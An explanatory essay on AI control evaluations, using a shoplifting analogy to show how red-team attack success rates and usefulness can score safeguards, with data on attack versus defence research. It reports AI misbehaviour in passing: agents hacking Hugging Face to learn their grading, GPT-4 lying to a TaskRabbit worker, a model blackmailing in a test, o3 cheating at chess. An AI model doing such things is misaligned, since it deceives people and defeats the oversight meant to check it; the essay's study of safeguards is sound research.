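# AI control evaluations as a way to score constructive safety work

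## What is a control evaluation, and what problem of credit could it solve?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if the system tried to defeat them. One group builds the safeguards. A second group plays an uncooperative AI system and tries to cause harm despite them. The test measures how often the attackers succeed and how much ordinary work the AI system can still do with the safeguards running.

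An organisation runs a control evaluation mainly to find out whether it can use an AI system that it has no good reason to trust. The same measurement might also help the people who build safeguards show that their work has succeeded, which they otherwise struggle to do.

### Alignment and control

Researchers usually explain control by contrast with alignment. Alignment means making an AI system want the right things, where "want" is shorthand for whatever tendencies training has left in the system. Control means limiting what the system can do if those tendencies turn out to be bad. As BlueDot Impact's *AI Control* puts it, an aligned AI does not want to harm people, while a controlled one cannot harm them even if it wants to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly separates an AI system's motivations from the options open to it in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025). Transformer's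 *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a journalist's account of a 2026 conference on control, traces the split to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguished "motivation selection" from "capability control".

Alignment and control are compatible, and AI companies use both. CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes alignment as the first line of defence and control as the second. It focuses on AI agents, which take actions on their own instead of only answering questions. CSET compares testing an agent before release to running a background check on a new employee, which is worth doing but which a sensible employer wouldn't rely on alone.

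The case for a second line of defence is that the first, alignment training, may not work. According to CSET, developers often cannot tell whether this training has steered a model away from dangerous behaviour or only made that behaviour more sporadic. More recently, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) said in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

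The argument sharpened in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation graded them. Much of the AI safety community took this as a sign that alignment is in crisis. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, treats it primarily as a security failure. The essay argues that known control methods would have prevented the incident, that OpenAI did not use them, and that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. The dispute over priorities remains open, but on either view somebody has to find out whether a given set of safeguards would hold.

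The word "control" also has wider senses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Both definitions apply even if the system is not resisting. The narrower sense, which assumes that it is, comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that set out control evaluations in late 2023. In Redwood Research's *AI Control*, an AI counts as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned, meaning that its tendencies conflict badly with what people intend.

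This definition has a practical advantage because, as Redwood Research notes, testers can check it by measuring what a model can do against the safeguards, without measuring what it is inclined to do. Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI system would sabotage a project. It could give the system many chances to do so and watch. If nothing happens, the system may be harmless, or it may have behaved well because it detected the test. The second explanation is plausible because models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did, as Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report*. A control evaluation assumes that the system is inclined to cause harm, so the testers plan the attacks themselves and check only whether one would get through. They still have to judge whether their attacks are as good as the ones the system could mount, which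 is hard.

Control evaluations also meet a need that older safety tests don't. For some years AI companies justified releasing a model largely by arguing that it couldn't do anything very dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written in early 2025, reported that researchers expected this argument to fail soon. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told the publication that the claim would then have to become "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". By July 2026 this had largely happened. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report in the Singapore document that several developers could no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from their models in biology, and that some said the same of cyberattacks. Once a model can do harm, the argument for its safety has to rely much more on the safeguards,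 so someone has to test them.

### The parts of the test

Retailers run a similar exercise in their own shops. Ritchey (2017), in *The Science of Shoplifting*, interviewed Read Hayes, a criminologist at the University of Florida whose team studies theft in more than 20 working stores. The researchers watch "penetration tester" thieves decide whether to steal, what to take and how. The staff and the thieves consent to this, and the thieves stop before leaving with the goods.

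Suppose a shop owner wants to turn this into a score for a new set of theft controls. She keeps the shop open as usual for a week and hires thieves to make 50 attempts among the ordinary customers. An umpire with no stake in the result rules on each attempt. If 4 of the 50 succeed, the thieves' success rate is 8%. The owner also looks at the till. If the shop normally makes 200 sales in a week and makes 190 with the controls in place, it has kept 95% of its trade. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is no harder than this.)

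A control evaluation has the same parts. The tasks, which correspond to the week's trading, are the ordinary jobs that an organisation wants the AI system to do. The defence is the safeguard or set of safeguards entered for scoring. A red team stands in for the uncooperative AI system. Transformer describes human red teamers who, often with help from AI, propose strategies that might defeat the safeguards; the test then shows whether the AI system can carry them out. A judge, either a person or a computer program, decides whether each attempt caused the harm in question.

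A control evaluation produces two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause the defined harm despite the defence. Usefulness is how much of the system's ordinary work still gets done with the defence in place.

Neither reading means much alone. A shop that locks every item in a steel cabinet will lose nothing to thieves but will sell very little. Hayes told Ritchey that a good deterrent makes a would-be thief think twice without making paying customers uncomfortable, and the builders of AI safeguards face a similar constraint. CSET describes a trade-off between how much security a safeguard adds, how much it reduces the AI agent's performance, and how much skilled human attention it requires. Safeguards that run on large AI models also consume computing power. A company racing its competitors may not accept these drawbacks, so a defence that scores well on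 security but badly on usefulness may never be used.

Hayes's thieves never walk out of the door, so somebody must decide beforehand what the judge should count as a theft. The designers of a control evaluation must likewise define harm in a way they can check without letting the real harm happen.

They also need a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A success rate of 8% measured with teenagers acting on impulse is a poor guide to the rate with professionals who have studied the position of every camera, so two shops could report the same 8% and differ greatly in how safe they are.

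The comparison with shoplifters is misleading in one respect. A shoplifter comes in from the street, whereas the AI system under suspicion does the work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave Transformer a closer comparison, with a bank that expects some of its tellers to be dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. CSET likewise compares AI agents to untrustworthy employees. In the shop example, the hired thief would have to work as a member of staff and serve customers between attempts. The owner could not just keep the suspect out, because she is paying for the suspect's work.

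Another difference matters more for how far anyone should trust the score. Hayes can recruit people who really do steal, but the red team has to imagine what the more capable AI system that a company will deploy in two years' time would do, because nobody can test it yet. CSET warns that current control evaluations rely on human-level red teaming, which may make it difficult to tell when a defence is no longer good enough for the most advanced agents.

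Control evaluations resemble red-teaming, penetration testing and benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report* defines red-teaming in its glossary as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Penetration testing is a simulated cyberattack by authorised experts who aim to find weaknesses and fix them. Both typically produce a list of failures. A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, and it produces a score that allows comparison. A control evaluation uses attackers, as the first two do, and also produces a comparable score, which makes it interesting as a way to give credit for safety work.

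### Builders, breakers and credit

A control evaluation needs a builder, a person or team that makes a defence, and a breaker, a person or team that tries to make a defence or a system fail. Security professionals call them the blue team and the red team.

Each would like recognition for good work, whether as money, publication, a job or the respect of colleagues. Some recognition depends on reputation or on the author's word. Verifiable credit is recognition based on a result that a third party can check without trusting the author.

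Breakers can often earn credit because they can show that they succeeded. A hired thief who beats the controls can put the stolen watch on the manager's desk. A researcher who finds an input that makes a guarded AI system misbehave can hand over the input, and anyone with access to the same system can try it. Such results are also easy to count. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in commercial use.

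A builder has the harder task of showing that the defence will withstand every attack anyone might try, including those nobody has thought of. No single object can go on the manager's desk to prove this. The builder can point to a period with no known thefts, but the record would look the same if no competent thief had tried, or if one had got away unnoticed. Failures are easier to reward mainly because it is easier for a breaker to show that a flaw exists than for a builder to convince others that there are none.

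Expert testing only partly closes the gap. The Singapore document notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and that current methods of mathematical verification cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave. If verification could give that assurance, a builder would have a proof that others could check line by line, which is close to the evidence a breaker can show. The document also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort attackers need to get past safeguards. But "harder to break than before" is a matter of degree, so builders can't get verifiable credit for it without an agreed way to measure it.

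This difficulty may have contributed to the slow start of control research, since people are probably less likely to build safeguards if they cannot show what they have achieved. CSET reports that none of the research papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 were about control. That figure is weak evidence about incentives, because the term dates only from December 2023 and a new field takes time to spread. Another plausible cause is that safeguards can slow down a company in a hurry.

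A control evaluation lets the builder of a defence make a claim that others can check and that is more limited than a promise that the defence will never fail. The builder reports what share of a red team's attempts succeeded on a fixed set of tasks, along with the number of attempts and the red team's knowledge and resources. An outsider who doubts the report can, given access, repeat the test or bring in a different red team, so the builder can show a result that others have had a fair chance to make worse. Other builders can test their own defences on the same tasks.

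Most people care about a larger claim. A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system wants to know what will happen in its own offices, where the attacker may be better than the red team. To base that decision on a score, it needs a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In early 2025 Chan told Transformer that tests of safeguards were still rudimentary and had no common standard, which made it nearly impossible to build credible safety cases on them. The field has grown since then, but a score still needs an argument to connect it to conditions outside the test.

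To judge whether control evaluations can solve the builder's problem, we therefore need to know whether the builder's score is as checkable as the breaker's demonstration, and what that score depends on.

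## Why is a demonstrated failure easier to reward than a working defence?

One example is enough to prove the breaker's existential claim that a system can fail, but the builder's claim that a defence holds is universal, covering every possible attack. Saghir, in *The verification asymmetry*, a 2026 essay on AI and computer security, connects this difference with computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

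### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a paper reports that a certain input makes a guarded AI system reveal a password. A reviewer should be able to check this in an afternoon, even if they have to enter the input twenty times because AI systems don't always respond the same way twice.

Even when a failure has been demonstrated, somebody has to judge whether it matters. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and then deciding it was only an ordinary bug.

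Suppose a paper reports that a new defence stopped all 200 of the attacks its builders tried. The reviewer can rerun those attacks. If they fail again, the reviewer has learned that the builders reported their results honestly, but the builders want credit for a defence that stops other attacks too. To test that, the reviewer has to invent adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of this particular defence. The reviewer also has to check that the guarded system still does its ordinary work. If none of the new attacks has succeeded after a month, either the defence is good or the reviewer is bad at finding attacks, so it is hard to decide how much the month's work should count in the defence's favour.

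Waiting for real attacks doesn't settle whether a defence works either. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, mentions using a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't show that the password is safe or refute an expert who insists it is unsafe, since somebody may guess it tomorrow.

Herley argues that one successful attack shows that a safeguard is not enough, but no observation can show that it is unnecessary. Organisations therefore keep adding safeguards, with no evidence for dropping or ranking them.

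A mathematical proof of security is of limited help. It starts from assumptions about what an attacker can do, as Herley notes, and a real attacker may violate them.

Herley does describe a kind of security claim that people can check, in which an organisation sets specific goals and observes whether a system meets them. But an attacker may use a method that the goals didn't cover, so a system can meet every goal and still fail. A control evaluation involves the same trade-off, since outsiders can check its score only because the score leaves out next year's attackers.

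The claim that a defence stops every attack can still have value even if nobody can prove it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories, which the philosopher Karl Popper thought improve as people find counterexamples and revise them. On this view, a defence gains credibility by surviving serious attempts to break it. Its builder can therefore earn credit, but only if someone competent tries to break it.

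### More attacks than defences

If attacking is easier than defending, published research should contain more attacks than defences. Zhang (2026) set out to count both in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, a position paper from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

Zhang hand-sorted the works cited by 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers on AI security and privacy, which organise the existing research in a fairly mature area. A work counted as an attack if it mainly contributed a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly contributed a way to prevent, detect or limit such exploitation. Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers that didn't clearly favour either side. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

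This imbalance is modest and depends heavily on which surveys are included. One of the 16, on attacks made without access to the model's internals, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on certified robustness (methods that prove a model's output won't change if someone alters the input by less than a set amount), cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before removing duplicates, Zhang's figures for all 16 surveys add up to 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Leaving out only the first survey lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out only the second raises it to 1.92.

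Zhang also examined 21 other surveys. The paper computes a ratio of attacks to defences for 15 of them, ranging from 0.31 to 5.13 with a mean of 2.15. A mean of ratios tends to exaggerate, since a survey with five attacks per defence and one with five defences per attack average 2.6 rather than 1. Pooling the papers in those 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 attacks per defence.

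In the main sample, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.10 to 1 at security venues (189 to 90) and by 1.12 to 1 at AI venues (332 to 297).

| Type of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50; IEEE S&P 3.00; NDSS 2.33; ACM CCS 1.95 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00; ICCV 10.00; CVPR 4.64 |
| General AI and machine learning | ICLR 0.95; ICML 0.84; NeurIPS 0.82; AAAI 0.71 |

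These figures complicate Zhang's thesis. The logical asymmetry is the same at NeurIPS as at USENIX Security, yet the surveys cite more defences than attacks from NeurIPS, so logic alone can't explain the imbalance. Zhang infers that each research community's norms also matter. Another possible reason is that a defence for an AI model is often a new training method, the sort of contribution machine learning conferences exist to publish. Either way, people who build defences can publish many papers where their community has an accepted way to judge the work.

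The two surveys that lean furthest towards defence hint at what such a way of judging might be. One covers certified robustness. The other covers a group of models with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a system's output can reveal about any one person's data, and cites 31 defence papers and no attacks. In both areas, a builder can publish a guarantee that others can check. This fits the idea that verifiable credit attracts builders, but the evidence is weak because a survey about a type of defence will naturally cite defences, a point Zhang makes about the defence-heavy surveys in general.

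### Why defences are harder to publish

Zhang's first explanation for the imbalance is novelty. An attack paper can be new because it uses a new method or applies an old one to a new target, and every newly released AI model is a new target. Zhang cites a survey that describes a surge, after the release of the GPT models, in membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A defence faces a higher bar, because it usually has to keep working against adaptive attacks before anyone counts it as a contribution.

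Reviewers also hold defences to a stricter standard. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under conditions that suit the attacker, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against many attackers without making the system slower or less useful. For example, in some systems several parties train a model together by sharing updates instead of data, and an attacker can try to reconstruct the private data from those updates. These attacks often work best when each update comes from a single training example, but a defence has to work in more realistic settings as well.

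Attack papers also make a more compelling story, because they show that people were wrong to trust a system. A defence paper reports that nothing bad happened in the tests, and a later attack may overturn that result. Defences can interfere with one another, so a change that makes a model harder to fool may make it leak more private data. A careful reviewer will also expect a defence paper to check for such side effects.

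A failure can also cost less to demonstrate than to prevent. Researchers can extract a neural network from a chip by measuring the chip's physical signals as it runs, with equipment that a university laboratory can buy. Preventing this may require redesigning the chip. Zhang concludes that academics are better placed to demonstrate weaknesses than to build and maintain protections for products. Companies build such protections but often keep them private, so the public record probably understates how much defensive work is done.

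These explanations are plausible, but Zhang supports them mainly with examples from the surveys. Counts of published papers can't show whether reviewers reject good defence papers or researchers write fewer of them because they take more work. The remedy depends on the cause. A conference could change its instructions to reviewers if they are too strict, but if the work costs too much, builders need money or cheaper ways to test what they make. Zhang leaves the choice of remedy to future research.

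### Is the imbalance a problem?

Zhang considers the objection that a young field should favour attacks because researchers can't defend a system sensibly until they know how it fails. Defences built too early may be weak or address the wrong threats. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people believed.

Zhang accepts this for some areas but replies that researchers have spent years cataloguing attacks in others, such as membership inference and the theft of models. There, one more attack paper is probably worth less than a better defence. Zhang adds that if the imbalance belonged to an early phase, it should have shrunk as the field matured. In the sample, attack and defence papers kept pace until about 2015, after which attacks pulled ahead, with the largest gap in 2021. (The gap narrows after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time that surveys take to cite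 recent work.)

The reply about timing is weaker than it looks, because Zhang's gap is a difference between two counts of papers, which widens as the field grows even if the ratio stays the same. If researchers publish 12 attacks and 10 defences one year, and 120 and 100 a few years later, the gap grows from 2 to 20 but the ratio is unchanged. The sample is evidence that the imbalance wasn't about to correct itself, but not that the incentives got worse.

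Recent work on alignment gives some support to the case for mapping threats first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. They could score each method because public benchmarks for these failures already existed, and they also checked that the trained models kept most of their general ability. The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Earlier work on demonstrating and measuring failures had thus made work on fixing them easier to reward. But this helps only with failures that people have already found and can measure, and a fixed benchmark doesn't adapt to a new defence the way an attacker would.

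Another objection is that too few defences are deployed. Many published defences go unused because they slow systems down, cost money or require new hardware, and more papers would not change that. Zhang largely agrees and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. Zhang still argues that a defence known only inside one company adds nothing to public knowledge of what works. This seems right where credit is concerned, since outsiders cannot check a defence they cannot examine.

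The limits of Zhang's sample affect all of these arguments. The sample reflects the work cited in surveys, which may differ from the work researchers produced, and Zhang acknowledges that it may not capture work on safety and alignment. It is reasonable evidence of an imbalance in AI security, particularly at security and computer vision conferences, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

### Breakers' evidence is open to challenge too

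A demonstrated failure is easier to reward than a working defence, but breakers sometimes get credit for a general claim when they have only proved that a failure can happen. Anyone with access can check a claim such as "this system produced this output under these conditions", because one example is enough to prove it. Showing that "AI systems tend to deceive their users" requires a measured rate and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

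The most developed version of this complaint comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange between a chimpanzee and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

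Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some well-known AI demonstrations. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model hiring a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretending to be blind so that the worker would do it. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model could not. OpenAI did not publish the instructions or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much prompting the lie required.

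In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did. The researchers took the result as a warning about models that hide their abilities. Summerfield and colleagues point out that it is equally consistent with models following instructions. They similarly criticise an experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee, because the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The experiment shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

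The critics say their criticism is selective. They don't deny that AI systems may scheme, and they praise the field for releasing code and data. They also accept some findings. For example, in one study the model o3 tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, and they agree that it often cheated. They object that the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones. Their paper dates from July 2025. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which had a real victim, weakens the suggestion that dangerous behaviour appears only in invented stories, though it doesn't fix the flaws in the older experiments.

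Security research has a similar problem. Several of the surveys in Zhang's sample report that attack papers use weak controls or choose a threat model that suits the attack. The complaint about scheming applies less to control evaluations, because the red team plays a hostile system on purpose and nobody concludes from its success that the real system is hostile. The complaint about favourable conditions still applies fully. If the red team has more access than a deployed AI system would have, builders learn less from its success than they appear to.

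Building a defence is riskier than breaking one. A demonstrated failure remains a valid example even if the breaker's general claim turns out to be wrong. But once a new attack defeats a defence, its builder can show only that it resisted some older attacks, and few people give much credit for that.

### The pattern in alignment research

Alignment research may not lean towards breakers the way AI security does. The closest equivalent to Zhang's count is *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue that groups papers by research agenda. Its section on evaluations lists 57 papers on attacking current models to see how the models behave, 13 on deception and 7 on scheming. Another section, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, lists 22 papers on control, 17 on monitoring models' written reasoning and 6 on safeguards that run alongside a model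 in use.

Those figures, which seem to favour breakers, cover only some of the agendas. Across all of them, the evaluation section has 183 papers and the other has 222. These totals don't settle the question, because neither section belongs wholly to one side. Many of the evaluations measure ability rather than failure, and the second section includes 17 papers on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) also says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. The count therefore probably misses work that lacks an agreed way to show success.

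There is better evidence on whether anyone checks what builders in alignment claim. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem", because researchers must justify confidence that an unacceptable failure will not happen. Navaie's pilot study examined ten alignment papers: four on training models on human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on the internal workings of models and one on robustness.

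None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but these were the papers on red-teaming and robustness, where such tests are the subject. The other six, on training and internal workings, reported none. The pilot suggests that independent checking is uncommon, but it is too small to give a reliable rate, and the true share could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also classified all the papers alone. A larger study, with a second person classifying the papers, is under way.

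Zhang's and Navaie's diagnoses are compatible because they concern different targets. Zhang thinks the field rewards finding weaknesses too much compared with fixing them. Navaie says mainstream AI research gives people little reason to break published results, and wants careers to benefit from finding flaws. Many people will read a paper that breaks a famous AI model. A researcher who spends a month attacking a colleague's little-known defence has a much smaller audience if the attack works, and probably no paper if it fails, even though the failed attacks are the evidence the colleague needs.

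There is also no accepted way to turn evidence from stress tests into a decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the methods for converting these tests into a number that could clear an AI system for deployment are "underdeveloped". Someone who builds a defence and wants credit for it therefore needs other people with a reason to attack that particular defence, and an agreed way to record the results.

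## How does a game against an attacker give a defence a score?

In a control evaluation, the evaluators can score a defence because they arrange the attacks themselves, so they know afterwards which actions were attempts to cause harm and can check which attempts worked. But a defence can get a good score because the attacks were weak, or because it stops the AI system from doing anything, so the score has to account for both.

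### The answer key

The red team can produce its attacks by instructing a model to cause harm or training it further to do so, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes. Suppose the red team puts a known flaw into 50 of 1,000 computer programs. The evaluators can look up those 50 and count how many got past the defence, as well as how many of the other 950 it blocked by mistake.

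Software engineers test bug-finding tools in much the same way. *EvilCoder* (2020) describes a system that automatically inserts vulnerabilities into existing programs. Because the testers know where each inserted bug is, they can count how many a tool misses. In ordinary software, they know only the bugs that someone has already found, so if a tool finds nothing new, they can't tell whether there was anything to find. However, *HyperPUT* (2022), a paper on generating whole faulty programs, acknowledges that artificial bugs aren't guaranteed to resemble real ones.

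Claims about what a model intends usually can't be checked against known answers. To score a tool that detects when an AI system is strategically deceiving people, testers would need examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples.

They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice misleads her, but probably as a trained reflex and not to make her believe anything in particular. Researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether a model is deceiving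 anyone or playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so its false statement may not be a lie.

Testers can investigate such cases by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with what the listener believes. Smith and colleagues think this is worth doing, but each kind of behaviour needs a separate investigation.

A control evaluation avoids the problem because the red team told the model to attack, so the evaluators only have to decide whether the harm happened.

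*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay on how alignment researchers could measure progress, draws the same contrast. Researchers who make AI systems run faster can measure speed and broadly agree that a better number means progress, while alignment researchers mostly have no such number. The essay says in a footnote that control is "substantially more numbers-go-uppy" by design, because control researchers can aim to make scheming AIs fail on standard testbeds.

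Evaluations outside control can have an answer key too. The essay proposes planting problems in models and scoring the tools that auditors use to find them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator examines each model and submits up to ten guesses, and a program checks whether any are right. This works for problems that researchers know how to plant. The main concern in the essay is that auditors will end up with tools that work only on planted problems. The same concern applies to artificial bugs.

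The answer key in a test of safeguards can also be wrong. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a benchmark that counted any use of certain tools as a successful attack, although some of those tools did nothing harmful. A defence therefore lost marks when it correctly allowed harmless actions. An answer key that leaves out a real kind of harm would make a defence look better than it is.

### From many attacks to one number

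Let *d* be a defence and *a* a whole attack strategy, rather than a single attempt. Let *h(d, a)* be the attack success rate of *a* against *d*, and *u(d)* the usefulness with *d* in place.

Averaging *h* over all the attacks would be a mistake. If nine strategies never work and a tenth works half the time, the average is 5%, but a competent attacker would use the tenth. The figure that matters is therefore the worst case:

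*H(d)* = the largest *h(d, a)* over all allowed attacks *a*

The threat model determines which attacks are allowed. An attacker who may read the defence's code has more strategies available than one who may not, so *H(d)* can only stay the same or rise when the evaluators relax the rules.

The blue team, which builds the defence, and the red team, which attacks it, will disagree about what is fair. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes that a judge settle this before anyone runs the attack. The red team names a harm it expects it could cause, an attack that might cause it and a test that would detect it. The blue team can object. The judge then decides whether the harm is serious enough to matter, whether the test would detect it and whether the attack is fair. If the proposal fails on any of these, the red team has to make a new one. The paper notes that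 this process had not been tried much in practice.

Nobody can calculate *H(d)* for a realistic system, because nobody can list every allowed attack. The evaluators can measure only this:

*M(d)* = the largest *h(d, a)* over the attacks that the red team tried

The red team tries only some of the allowed attacks, so *M(d)* can't exceed *H(d)*, leaving aside luck in the sampling. The measured worst case is therefore optimistic, and an incompetent red team makes every defence look good.

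Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe this problem for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. They call the gap between the true and the measured risk "obscurity", because a defence can make successful attacks hard to find without removing them.

Uesato and colleagues attacked published defences with a stronger method and showed that the original scores could be far too high. On one set of images, a defence called PixelDefend had kept 75% accuracy under its original test, while adversarial training had kept 47%. The stronger attack reduced PixelDefend to below 10%. For adversarial training, they could show only that the true figure was somewhat below 47%. Anyone choosing between the two by their original scores would probably have chosen the weaker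 defence.

Luck can instead make the measured success rate too high. Suppose that ten strategies each have a true success rate of 4%, and the red team makes 500 attempts with each. The highest of the ten measured rates will, on average, be a little over 5% by chance. Evaluators can avoid this error by choosing the strongest strategy on one batch of attempts and measuring it on a fresh batch, but they have no similar fix for strategies that nobody thought of.

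Evaluators can partly compensate for the red team's limitations by giving it advantages that a real attacker wouldn't have, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests. The resulting score is more cautious, but it no longer estimates how often attacks would succeed in real use.

### Why usefulness has to count

If the score consisted of *M(d)* alone, a defence that blocks every action would win.

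Real defences sometimes come close to this. *Kairos* (2026) compares defences for AI agents against outsiders who try to hijack them. In one set of tests, two of the defences had attack success rates so low that they would look excellent on that measure alone, but the agents using them completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of their users' tasks while under attack.

Many papers nonetheless report only the attack success rate. *The Price of Safety* (2026) finds that this is true of most work on defences that protect an AI agent's stored memory from tampering. It also cites an earlier test of a different kind of defence, a detector of malicious instructions. When nobody was attacking, the detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks a model completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

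One solution is for the evaluators to discard every defence below a minimum level of usefulness and rank the rest by *M(d)*, with the lowest value winning. Whoever intends to use the AI system should choose the minimum, since it depends on how much lost work they can tolerate. They should choose it before they see the results, or somebody will be tempted to pick a minimum that makes a favoured defence win.

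The evaluators must also say whether they measure usefulness with or without attacks. *Kairos* reports both. Without attacks, agents using the paper's own defence completed 51.7% of a set of open-ended tasks, compared with 53.3% for undefended agents. During attacks, they completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5%. A defence could therefore meet a required minimum on one measure and miss it on the other. The measure without attacks is the more natural choice for a control evaluation, because the usual worry is about a system that does honest work nearly all the time and rarely attacks.

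### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two builders enter defences A and B in a control evaluation. The red team has a list of strategies written before either defence existed. For each defence, it runs a short trial to find the strategy that works best, then makes 500 fresh attempts with that strategy.

Of the 500 attempts against each defence, 40 (8%) succeed against A and 20 (4%) against B. The AI system keeps 95% of its usefulness with A and 80% with B.

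If the usefulness floor is 90%, A wins because B doesn't qualify. If the floor is 75%, both qualify, and B wins because attacks against it succeed half as often. The measurements are the same in both cases, so which defence is better depends on how much usefulness is needed.

With 500 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 5.9% to 10.7% for A and from about 2.6% to 6.1% for B. These intervals use the Wilson formula, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend in *Position* for AI tests with few data points. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

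The right way to compare A and B is to calculate an interval for the difference between them, which runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points. This excludes zero, so B does seem to resist these particular attacks better, even though the two separate intervals overlap slightly. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the red team made five attempts on each of 100 tasks, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others, the real uncertainty is probably greater. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard formulas also performed poorly on small tests with related questions.

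Most defences have a setting that makes them stricter or more lenient, so each can produce a range of points rather than a single one like A or B. For example, a defence might give each action a suspicion rating and block everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest work. Evaluators can measure both at several thresholds and plot the results as a safety–usefulness curve. They have to search for the best attack again at each threshold, because the strategy that works best against a lenient setting may fail against a strict one.

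If one defence has the lower attack success rate at every level of usefulness, it is better whatever the floor. If the curves cross, which defence is better depends on the floor. The curve also shows progress that a single score would miss. Suppose someone raises B's usefulness from 80% to 89% while its attack success rate stays at 4%. B's score at a floor of 75% doesn't change, and B still doesn't qualify at a floor of 90%, although most users would be glad of the improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar point about the design of AI systems in general, and recommends research that measures such trade-offs and makes better combinations possible.

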